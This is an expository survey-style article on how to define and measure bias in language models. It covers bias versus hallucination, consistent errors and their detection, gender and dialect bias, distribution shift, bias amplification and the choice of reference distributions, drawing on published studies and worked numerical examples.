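Suppose a model is repeatedly asked for one fact about a politician, and the reference gives favourable and unfavourable true facts each 50% of the time. The model gives a favourable true fact 70% of the time, an unfavourable one 10% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Its distance from the reference is 0.40, the sum of its excess of favourable facts (0.20) and of false ones (0.20). Now suppose its developer removes every falsehood and the ratio of favourable to unfavourable facts stays at seven to one. The hallucination rate falls to zero, but the model now gives favourable facts 87.5% of the time, so the distance is still 0.375.

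### Four combinations

A model can therefore have either fault without the other. The table uses the engineer stories and another invented case, in which a model must name the birth season of each of four people, one born in each season.

| | No false answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased** | 90% of fictional engineers are men | The model says "spring" for everyone |
| **Unbiased** | Half of fictional engineers are women | The model picks a season at random each time |

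The reference for the stories is equal shares of women and men. Neither model's stories contain false claims, because a reader does not take a character's gender as a claim about real engineers. Kalai and colleagues likewise exempt fiction from their argument that models should not produce confident falsehoods.

Bias without falsehood also occurs outside fiction, as the politician example shows. A model could also answer questions about men correctly but reply "I don't know" to equally easy questions about women. It would never hallucinate, but it would be biased relative to a reference that requires equally helpful answers about both groups.

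Both season models have a hallucination rate of 75%, but only the one that always says "spring" leans towards an answer. For the condition "questions about birth seasons", the reference is the average of the four correct answers, or 25% for each season. The model that guesses at random also gives each season 25% of the time, so its distance from the reference is zero. The model that always says "spring" has a distance of 0.75.

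This result depends on treating all four questions as one condition. If each person's question were its own condition, the reference would give the correct season a probability of 1, the random guesser would be 0.75 away from it on every question, and both models would be biased. Whether DeepSeek-V3's birthday guesses are an example of falsehood without bias depends on the same choice. They are if its guesses for many people show no overall leaning, although three guesses for one person cannot establish that. If the only standard is that person's true birthday, the guesses are biased.

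### Whether bias is reducible to hallucination

After defining bias, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that it is "not reducible to hallucination". They present this as a consequence of the definition and give no separate argument. Three premises seem to support it: a biased output need not be false, bias is a property of a distribution under a condition, and bias is structured while hallucination is not.

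The premise about falsehood is correct and is enough to prove the literal claim. Both story models have a hallucination rate of zero, but their distances from equal shares are 0.40 and 0, so no calculation based only on hallucinations could tell them apart.

The premise about distributions is also true, but it does less to separate the concepts, because a hallucination rate comes from a distribution too.

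A persistent error, meaning the same false answer in every run and wording, is as structured and replicable as any stereotype, so the premise about structure is false. If a question has one right answer and the reference puts all its probability on that answer, the sum in the formula above is zero and the bias score equals the hallucination rate. A persistent error then has a distance of 1, so it meets the definition of bias.

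This is the most serious objection to separating bias cleanly from hallucination. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cannot easily dismiss it, because their reference is not limited to fair responses, and they allow the acceptable outputs to depend on "task objectives". Giving the right answer is an obvious objective for a factual question. On such questions, hallucination therefore becomes a special case of bias, though not all bias is hallucination.

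One could reply that only fairness norms count, since the sentence stating the paper's conclusion describes bias as relative to "normative fairness constraints", which is narrower than the definition a few lines earlier. Under this reading, wrong birthdays are a bias only if the errors treat groups unfairly. But the narrower definition would also exclude technical biases, such as a preference for "yes" over "no" regardless of the question.

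Another reply is that a factual question often has more than one acceptable answer. In one of Kalai and colleagues' models, the training distribution gives the right answer with probability α and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α. If this distribution is the reference and α is 0.7, a model that always says "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of zero and a distance of 0.7. The two measures therefore differ even on factual questions when abstaining is acceptable. But this does not help with persistent errors, because if the reference excludes false answers, the distance on a single question is always at least as large as the hallucination rate.

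A better solution is to separate bias from inaccuracy through the choice of conditions. If the list of conditions contains only groups of questions with different right answers, as in the season example, isolated mistakes largely cancel and a common leaning remains. A model that persistently gave each of the four people a different wrong season would still have a distance of zero. If the list contains single questions, the definition measures inaccuracy as well as bias. Either choice is legitimate, but a report of bias should specify which one it uses, since a persistent error about one birthday and a tendency to describe women as less competent call for different responses.

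### Persistent and random errors

How much the overlap matters in practice depends on how often hallucinations persist. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models, including several from Meta's Llama series, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They varied the structure of each prompt without changing the question, for instance by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples before the question.

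One question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different answers when the order of the options changed. Its instruction-trained version chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked twice might notice the first model's uncertainty, but the second model's consistent answers would not alert the doctor to the risk.

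Ganesh and colleagues define "ambiguity" as the share of questions whose answer changes at least once. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, ambiguity was between 50% and 61% for five of the six models in their main results, while accuracy barely changed. The sixth, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had an ambiguity of 31%. Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model, had almost the same accuracy, about 35%, but an ambiguity of 61%.

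By contrast, on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, ambiguity was only 17% to 23%, and most errors were consistent. This difference makes sense if models learn popular myths from their training text but guess at obscure medical facts.

The comparison between the benchmarks is not entirely fair, because Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT but the worked examples for TruthfulQA. Shuffling options may disturb models more. It can also make a bias look random. A model that always chose the last option would give a different medical answer after each shuffle, even though its preference for that position was systematic. Ambiguity can't fall as researchers add more prompt structures, because a single change in the answer is enough for a question to count as ambiguous.

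They therefore sorted the answers to individual questions by self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompt structures give the same answer. They called a question consistent if this probability was at least 0.8. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a self-consistency of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above the threshold. An 85% to 15% split gives 0.745, so the question counts as random even if the more common answer is correct.

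Some researchers call random but plausible falsehoods confabulations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used the term in a 2024 paper on detecting them with semantic entropy. The method collects several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

Entropy is calculated from P(g), the share of answers in group g. If a model gives three different birthdays in three runs, the entropy is 1.58 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If it repeats the same birthday in every run, the entropy is zero whether the birthday is right or wrong.

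In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this weakness affects error detection. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. This is a strict test, since a model that gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time would pass it only 46% of the time.

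Each detector's score is how often it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Detectors trained on a model's internal activity did better, but they also scored lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

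On science questions, Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. They repeated the same prompt instead of rewording it, so some of the self-consistent errors might disappear with a different wording. Their largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, are also well behind the current frontier.

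Different models seldom shared these errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Most of the errors were therefore probably not widespread myths that both models had learned, although the larger Llama model may have known more of the answers. Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to improve detection, by passing one model's answer through another and combining evidence from the internal activity of both. With Llama 3.1 70B checking Qwen2.5 7B, the detection score for self-consistent errors in science questions rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

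Ganesh and colleagues similarly concluded that four detectors, all of which rely on some form of uncertainty, detect consistency and not correctness. On three benchmarks, the detectors' average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6 of 12. The conclusion is slightly too strong given those six results, but it fits TruthfulQA, the benchmark with the most persistent errors, where none of the detectors separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

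In the same study, giving models retrieved documents made more answers consistently correct but turned some persistent errors into random ones. Rewording a question often changed which document the software retrieved, and the answer changed with it. An evaluator who measured only persistent errors would have overstated the improvement.

An error can also vary between runs and still lean in one direction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, when the correct answer is 1. Semantic entropy would detect the variation, but averaging the answers would not remove the error because they were all too high.

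### Gender bias in unsupported text

Some hallucinations are also part of a social bias. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Alpaca, write reference letters from short biographies. They made female and male versions of the biographies by changing the names and gendered words. They obtained 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

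Both models described men in more "agentic" language, which presents a person as a leader or as taking the initiative. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive. For example, given the same biography, it described a woman as great to work with and a man as a standout in the industry. These differences between groups of letters are a bias relative to a reference that treats men and women with the same biography alike.

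Wan and colleagues then asked whether hallucinated text made the bias worse. They used a separate program to find sentences the biography didn't support and treated those as hallucinations, following the broad definition from research on summaries. Much of the text that fits this definition is praise, such as calling someone a joy to work with, which a biography could hardly prove or disprove.

Wan and colleagues compared the unsupported sentences with the full letters, testing whether the sentences were more formal, positive or agentic for men and less so for women. Six of the 12 tests were significant. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were more formal and positive than its full letters for men, and less agentic for women. Alpaca's were more positive for men, and less formal and less agentic for women. They concluded that hallucination propagates and amplifies gender bias.

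The other six tests weaken this conclusion. Their p-values were 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference went strongly in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were less agentic and more positive than its full letters for both men and women. On every measure in both models, unsupported text differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders. Showing amplification would require comparing the gap between men and women in the unsupported sentences with the gap in the full letters. The study gives good evidence that the letters were biased, but not that hallucination widened the gap.

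### Stereotypes as a cause of false answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested the opposite direction, whether social bias causes hallucination. They wrote short passages about several people and changed only the social attributes of two of them. Each passage fitted a stereotype, contradicted it or gave both people the same attribute. In one passage that contradicts a stereotype, a neighbour with post-traumatic stress disorder calms another neighbour, who has wavy hair and is about to break a coffee table. The model has to choose which of four people reacted violently. Any wrong choice contradicts the passage, so it counts as a hallucination.

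The dataset contains more than 11,000 entries on age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status. Zhang and colleagues gave it to seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. All seven made the most errors on passages that contradicted a stereotype and the fewest on passages that fitted one. Five had error rates above 12% on the contradicting passages, while GPT-4o mini stayed below 6% on every type.

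To test for a causal effect, they compared matched passages with McNemar's test. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model errs only on the passage that contradicts the stereotype, and c the number in which it errs only on the one that fits. Pairs with the same result in both versions do not count. The test statistic is

X = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If b were 60 and c were 30, X would be 10, which chance alone would reach only about 0.2% of the time.

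Each model had 15 comparisons, three for each of the five kinds of bias, for a total of 105. Of these, 85 were significant, compared with about five expected by chance. Passages that contradicted a stereotype differed significantly from passages that fitted it in 32 of 35 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini on age and gender, and Mistral 7B on religion. Passages that fitted a stereotype differed less reliably from those where both people had the same attribute, with 19 of 35 comparisons significant.

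Zhang and colleagues varied what they call the "bias state", which is a feature of the text, not of the model's output distribution. Their experiment shows that contradicting a stereotype in the text causes more errors. Attributing those errors to the model's own bias requires assuming that the model has learned an association, such as one between PTSD and violence, that sometimes overrides what the text states.

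The effect was significant when the model confused the two people with contrasting attributes, but not when it chose one of the bystanders. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that passages contradicting stereotypes are harder to process because they are unusual. Greater difficulty alone would probably cause more errors of both kinds.

The passages are also counterfactual pairs, so a higher error rate on one version is a bias relative to a reference that requires equal accuracy. Each wrong answer is a hallucination, so this bias is partly made up of hallucinations and may also cause them.

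Such errors may be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. When a model confused the two people with contrasting attributes, its confidence was close to that for a correct answer, and higher than when it chose a bystander. A detector that flags low-confidence answers would therefore be more likely to miss the errors that stereotypes make more common.

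## How bias differs from distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, whereas bias is a relation between a model and a reference. Zhang and colleagues' models made more errors on passages that contradicted a stereotype, so their overall error rates would rise if users sent more such passages, even if the models stayed the same. Shift can also change a bias score or cause a bias.

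### Two kinds of shift

Let μ(x) be prompt x's share of all prompts, and let q(y|x) be the reference, as before. In covariate shift, the mix of prompts changes from μ(x) to μ′(x), but the right answer to each prompt, given by q(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos and then has to do so in cartoons.

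In concept shift, the right answer to a prompt changes, so q(y|x) becomes q′(y|x). For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change within a year after a developer collects the training data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to every possible change.

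*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups in the data change. For example, a certain dialect might make up 1% of the training text but 10% of users' prompts.

If the model is fixed, covariate shift does not change its distance from the reference on any given prompt, because p(y|x) and q(y|x) both stay the same. Concept shift can change that distance because it changes the reference.

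### Scores that depend on the mix of prompts

Many tests report one bias score averaged over conditions:

average distance = Σ w(S) TV(p(y|S), q(y|S))

Here w(S) is the share of prompts that fall under condition S. Suppose the invented engineer model is 0.40 away from equal shares on engineer prompts and matches its reference on everything else. If half the prompts in a test concern engineers, the average is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. If 5% of users' prompts concern engineers, the average in use is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.10, the same model would fail on the first average and pass on the second.

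The distance for engineer prompts is 0.40 in both settings, because p(y|S) describes only the outputs for prompts in S. The repaired definition checks each condition separately, so the model fails in both settings. The average of 0.02 is still correct as a measure of how far the model deviates on a typical request.

The mix of prompts within S can still affect the score, just as the share of English requests affected the pooled distance of the invented two-language model. To get comparable scores, an evaluator has to fix the mix within each condition or use narrower conditions.

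### Bias without shift, and shift without bias

Suppose women make up 20% of the engineers in a model's training stories, the model reproduces that share exactly, and users send the same mix of prompts as the training data contained. There is no distribution shift, but the model has a bias of 0.30 measured against equal shares. It would be unbiased if the training text were the reference. Bias can therefore occur without distribution shift.

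Real models also acquire bias while the test stays fixed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through its initial training. The test, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. It rose from 0.46 before training to 0.59 after 66,200 steps.

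On pairs about religion, for example, training raised the score from 0.21 to 0.42, oddly bringing it closer to an even split (0.50). An untrained model has no stereotypes, so the initial 0.21 probably reflects something about the sentences, such as their length. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but the changes must come from training.

Training data do not determine a model's bias in any simple way. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that speech translation models did not closely follow how often each term was masculine or feminine in their training data.

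Shift can also occur without bias. A model that matches its reference on every prompt will match it under any mix of prompts. Even if shift makes a model less accurate, its errors need not favor one answer over another. A program trained on photos might mistake cartoon cats for dogs exactly as often as cartoon dogs for cats. With equal numbers of each, it would give both answers half the time, so it would be unbiased for the condition "all cartoons" despite its errors on individual pictures.

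### The bias amplification paradox

A shift between training data and test prompts can also make a model appear to amplify the bias in its data. The clearest demonstration comes from image generation. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why a model that learns to fit its training data would amplify the bias in that data.

They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They then compared the percentage of women in these images, G, with the percentage in training images whose captions named the occupation, T:

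amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification here is the total variation distance from equal shares in the generated images minus the same distance in the training images, in percentage points. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, which gives an apparent amplification of 15 points.

But many captions stated the person's gender, unlike the test prompts. Among engineer images, women made up 40% of those with gendered captions and 10% of those without. The model did not amplify the skew relative to the images without gendered captions, which resemble the prompts more closely. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

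Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, choosing training captions that were progressively more like the prompts:

| Training captions used | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar, without gender words | 4.35 |

Similarity mattered partly because a word can have several meanings. Training captions containing "president" often referred to heads of companies, while the presidents in the generated images looked like national leaders.

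When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. The figure is this low partly because more than half the captions stated a gender and the model nearly always followed it. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch, but not necessarily all of it. With the closest matching, amplification was still 1.11 points for the "face" prompt and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the remainder. The correction also does not make the images less biased relative to equal shares, a baseline that does not depend on the training captions. Women are still only 10% of the generated engineers, a distance of 0.40.

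### Similar comparisons for text

The prompts used to test language models can also differ from ordinary text. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-2 favoured "he" over "she" more strongly after template prompts than after naturally occurring sentences.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with its training text, Dolma. They sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They also generated more than 3 million model responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …". The average total variation distance from equal shares was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the model's output.

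They concluded that the model amplifies the bias in its training data. Although they cite the work on images, they did not restrict the training text to passages resembling their prompts, so some of the 0.10 increase may come from the same kind of mismatch. For example, the training text may already have named the engineer, while the prompt leaves the engineer's gender open.

Two later versions of the model, trained further to follow instructions, had distances of 0.21 and 0.25. The second version had the same distance as the training data, but it overrepresented women in most occupations, whereas the data overrepresented men. Comparing the versions also involves a shift in prompts, because the original model received unfinished statements and the other two received questions.

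In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through three stages of further training. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, and the prompts did not state the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose from 2.31 times the original model's odds at the first stage to 2.77 at the second and 3.14 at the third. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 10% share of women to about 26%.

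The original model again received a different kind of prompt, which could account for part of the first jump. The three later versions shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their odds ratios overlap. The data used in the first stage do not explain the increase, since female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

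A mismatch does not explain every case of amplification, either. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly retrains a language model on synthetic text and measures, within each profession, how much lower a probability the model assigns to biographies of one gender than to those of the other. Over five rounds, the gap grew from 0.50 to 0.57 for dietitians and from 0.10 to 0.19 for comedians, though it shrank for DJs.

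### Dialect

Dialect is a harder case because the shift may cause the bias. More than 30 million people speak African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for AAE. It made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of them, and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational text. Even these figures may be too high, because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the sampled documents that a classifier had labelled as AAE. Most of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE.

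For a model trained on such text, AAE is far more common in use than in training, which is a subpopulation shift. If the model handles AAE worse as a result, the shift has caused a bias. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes many cases of algorithmic bias to such shifts. It also shows that enforcing fairness during training can make performance in use worse, so a standard remedy may not work even when the cause is known.

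Removing the shift might not remove the bias. If 5% of users wrote in AAE and 5% of the training text was in AAE, the proportions would match, but the model would still have seen 19 times as much text in other varieties of English.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the cause of the accuracy gap between AAE and standard English at each stage of building a model. The tokenizer splits AAE into slightly more pieces per word, so Yang tested its effect by making nine models read text one character at a time instead. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. Yang also compared gradients, the changes that a text would make to a model's weights during training. The gradients for two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, differed more than those for two unrelated documents in standard English. This suggests that what a model learns from one dialect transfers poorly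 to the other, which would make the scarcity of AAE in training data more harmful.

Later training can add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American Language. Including more African American Language in the initial training text would not necessarily correct this fault in how replies are scored.

### An audit of silent correction

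*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models continue African American English (AAE) text in the same dialect. It uses 17,479 AAE tweets, each paired with a Standard American English translation by Google's Gemini. The researchers split both versions of each tweet into an opening and an ending. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

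The main measure compares the probabilities of the two endings after each opening:

b_SAE = log P(SAE ending | SAE opening) − log P(AAE ending | SAE opening)

b_AAE = log P(AAE ending | AAE opening) − log P(SAE ending | AAE opening)

LP = average of (b_SAE − b_AAE)

Each b is positive if the model prefers the ending that matches the opening. LP is zero if the preference for a match is equally strong in both dialects, so the measure takes equal treatment of the dialects as its standard. All six models had positive scores:

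| Model | LP |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 57.26 |
| Phi-4 | 60.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 68.89 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 70.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.29 |

A positive LP does not necessarily mean that a model corrects the dialect. A model with a b_SAE of 30 and a b_AAE of −10 has the same LP, 40, as a model with a b_SAE of 50 and a b_AAE of 10, but only the first prefers the standard ending after an AAE opening. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemma 3, which has the highest LP, picked the AAE ending after an AAE opening 63% of the time.

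Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are under a model, gives better evidence of correction. After AAE openings, all six models had lower perplexity on the SAE endings than on the AAE ones. However, people wrote the AAE endings and a language model wrote the SAE ones. Machine-written text may be more predictable to models in any dialect, so some of the difference could be unrelated to AAE.

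The multiple-choice results are less stable. Phi-4 chose the matching ending 40% of the time after AAE openings and 79% after SAE ones. When the researchers cut each sentence at its midpoint instead, the figure for AAE rose to 60%. They attribute this to awkward joins between an opening in one dialect and an ending in the other. Phi-4's LP changed little, from 60.64 to 62.36.

The models also classified the sentiment of both versions of each tweet. To limit the effect of translation errors, the researchers kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after Gemini translated the standard version back into AAE. Gemma 3 still labeled 13% of these tweets differently in the two dialects, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48%. Llama's labels often changed even between two AAE versions of a tweet, so part of its 48% is probably random error.

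In the audit, the researchers also added a fixed "dialect direction" to the models' internal activations without retraining them. On a separate set of test items, this raised Phi-4's rate of choosing the AAE ending after an AAE opening from 39% to 58% and lowered its LP from 60.6 to 48.2. The model's existing weights therefore contained enough knowledge of AAE for it to match the dialect more often. A shortage of AAE in training may explain why standard English became the default, but it does not imply that the model cannot continue in AAE.

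### References that go out of date

Concept shift can make the reference used to measure bias out of date. Suppose an old workforce survey found that 10% of engineers were women, and a new one finds 16%. The invented engineer model matches the old survey exactly and is 0.06 from the new one. A newer model that makes 16% of engineers women would be 0.06 from the old survey, so an evaluator still using that survey would wrongly rank the newer model as more biased. An equal-shares reference avoids this problem because it does not depend on the workforce.

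Even the latest statistics lag behind the present. *FinGPT* (2023), which introduces a Finnish language model, compares the gender of names the model gave to people in various occupations with labour data that Statistics Finland published in 2020, the most recent available, and finds that the two broadly agree. Gadhia and colleagues used US figures for 2025 and describe them as a reference point, not a target that models should match.

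Language also changes over time. The dialect audit takes its tweets from a corpus introduced in 2016, so its examples of AAE are at least ten years old. A model that has learned how people write the dialect now might assign some of them low probability only because they are old.

Recording the date of the reference makes such problems easier to spot. When the answer depends on the date, the prompt can include it too. "Write a story about an engineer in 1990" and "Write a story about an engineer in 2026" are different prompts, each with its own reference, so a new survey of today's engineers is no reason to change the reference for the 1990 prompt.

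## Candidate reference distributions and the results each gives

The repaired definition and DivDist both let the researcher choose the reference distribution, and that choice can decide whether a model counts as biased and in which direction. The invented engineer model writes about women in 10% of its stories. Suppose this time that women hold 15% of engineering jobs and make up 8% of the engineers in the model's training text.

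| Reference | Women in the reference | Model's distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.40 | Too few women |
| Workforce | 15% | 0.05 | Too few women |
| Training text | 8% | 0.02 | Too many women |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the model is biased only relative to equal shares. With 0.01, it is biased against women relative to two of the references and in favour of women relative to the third. The total variation distance has no sign, so an evaluator has to report the direction of the bias separately.

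Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on the reference. If the developer raises the share of women to 15%, the distance from the workforce falls to zero and the distance from equal shares falls to 0.35, but the distance from the training text rises to 0.07. Raising the share from 15% towards 50% further reduces the distance from equal shares but increases the distance from the workforce.

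Fifty stories are too few to measure the two smaller distances. The standard error of the measured share would be about four percentage points, so an evaluator couldn't reliably tell a true share of 10% from 8% or 15%.

### Equal shares

An equal-shares reference assumes that nothing in the prompt justifies favouring one group over another. It is appealing partly because it needs no outside data. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) applies it to job advice. In the paper's prompts, a user's friend has lost a job and may have to return to another country without a new one, so the user asks what work the friend could look for.

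They varied the friend's country of origin (25 countries), pronouns (four sets, which in English were "he", "she", "they" and "xe") and the wording (three templates), and ran each resulting prompt 50 times. That makes 15,000 prompts for each combination of model, prompt language and country of residence. In total, they ran 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German on five models from the Llama family.

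A separate model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and people agreed with its choice for 87.6% of a sample of 250 job titles. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues then measured how far the results were from a uniform distribution, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the L2 norm, which is based on squared differences. The two measures gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation above 0.99.

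Llama 3 8B Instruct had the lowest scores. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Basque text, spread its advice more evenly over the 22 categories, but women and non-binary people were almost absent from some of them. Llama 3 Instruct suggested some categories much more often than others but kept the mix of pronouns the same in each.

"Equal shares" can mean that each job category has an equal share, or that each pronoun has an equal share within each category. A hypothetical model that recommended nursing to everyone would match the equal-pronoun reference exactly, but its distance from an even spread over 22 categories would be 0.95.

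Some of the measured differences between models may be noise. In English, the version of Llama 3 without instruction training suggested only 7,837 jobs, compared with 281,124 for the Instruct version. Divided among 22 categories, 25 countries and four sets of pronouns, that averages fewer than four jobs per combination without instruction training and about 128 with it. Chance inflates distances most in small samples, so a comparison by country and gender together favours the Instruct version. Noise is a much smaller concern for gender alone, where the version without instruction training still had about 89 jobs per combination.

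Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform reference may be the wrong one, since a society may not need as many architects as teachers, and countries may reasonably differ in their mix of jobs. They add that the best reply may be to ask about the friend's qualifications. A model that always did this would suggest no jobs to compare with the reference.

### Population statistics

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ideal from empirical references and applies both to the same outputs. People specify an ideal reference, such as equal treatment of all groups, whereas an empirical reference comes from observed data. The paper defines "stereotype bias" as the difference between a model's descriptions of different groups, and "deviation bias" as the difference between those descriptions and US population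 statistics.

Four models from 2024 wrote 200-word descriptions of people, each ending with a list of the person's occupation, social class, religion, politics and sexual orientation. In one version of the test, the prompt gave only the person's first name. For gender, the names were the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century. Each name was used for five descriptions, which made 500 for each gender.

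OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made 99.8% of the people with male names liberal. That is 499 out of 500, and the remaining one was conservative. To compare such a count with the population, Wang and colleagues used a binomial test. If the reference share is q, the probability of getting exactly k liberals in n descriptions is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply a reference for men of about 26% liberal, 28% conservative and 42% neutral. A model that matched this reference would produce about 130 liberals in 500 descriptions, so chance cannot explain GPT-4o mini's 499. The model's total variation distance is about 0.73 from this reference and 0.66 from equal thirds, so it is far from both.

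A reference of equal treatment gives the opposite result, that GPT-4o mini is nearly unbiased on politics. The model made almost everyone liberal, whatever gender, ethnicity or age the name suggested. Its stereotype score for politics was 0.007, where zero means that all groups get the same distribution. Compared with the population, the model is severely biased, with a deviation score of 0.889 out of a maximum of 1.

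The deviation score has its own weakness, since collecting more descriptions can raise it even if the model stays the same. This is because the score is the share of binomial tests with a significant result, not a measure of distance from the reference. GPT-4o mini made 2% of the people with male names Buddhist, compared with about 1% in the reference, and with 500 descriptions the difference was significant. The model also made 2% of the people with typically white names Buddhist, again compared with about 1%, but with only 50 descriptions the difference was not significant.

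Population statistics also have to measure the same thing as the model's answers. The sources for the political reference include a Pew Research Center report on party affiliation, so "liberal" probably stands for Democrats and "neutral" for independents. Many Democrats don't call themselves liberal, and many independents have firm political views. A survey about ideology would give different shares, but the liberal share would still be far below 99.8%.

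Wang and colleagues used only US statistics, although a first name doesn't place a person in the United States. Their prompts also listed the permitted answers, which may have led the models to give answers they otherwise wouldn't have. For occupations, they compared groups only with each other because they found real-world distributions hard to obtain. They call deviation bias purely descriptive, because real-world figures may reflect existing inequities.

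### Training text and a model's own average

Using the training text as the reference shows what training and sampling have added to the data. Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo with its training text in this way. This choice assumes that reproducing the data is neutral, however skewed the data are. Researchers can also choose text that the model was never meant to copy. For example, Fang and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, compared news written by language models with news written by people and found that the models underrepresented minority groups.

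A model's own average can also serve as the reference. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and three language models then extracted the other attributes from the story. The measure of association is the lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b|a) / P(b)

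Here P(b|a) is the share of characters with attribute b when the prompt specifies attribute a, and P(b) is their share overall. Le Jeune and colleagues kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. This left 1,580 associations, including one between non-binary characters and creative jobs that appeared in all 23 models. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged between 20 and 45 of each model's associations to be harmful.

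This approach needs no census, so it works for attributes and countries without good statistics. But it can't detect a slant that is the same in every story. If a model made 10% of the characters women in every occupation, the lift would always be 1.

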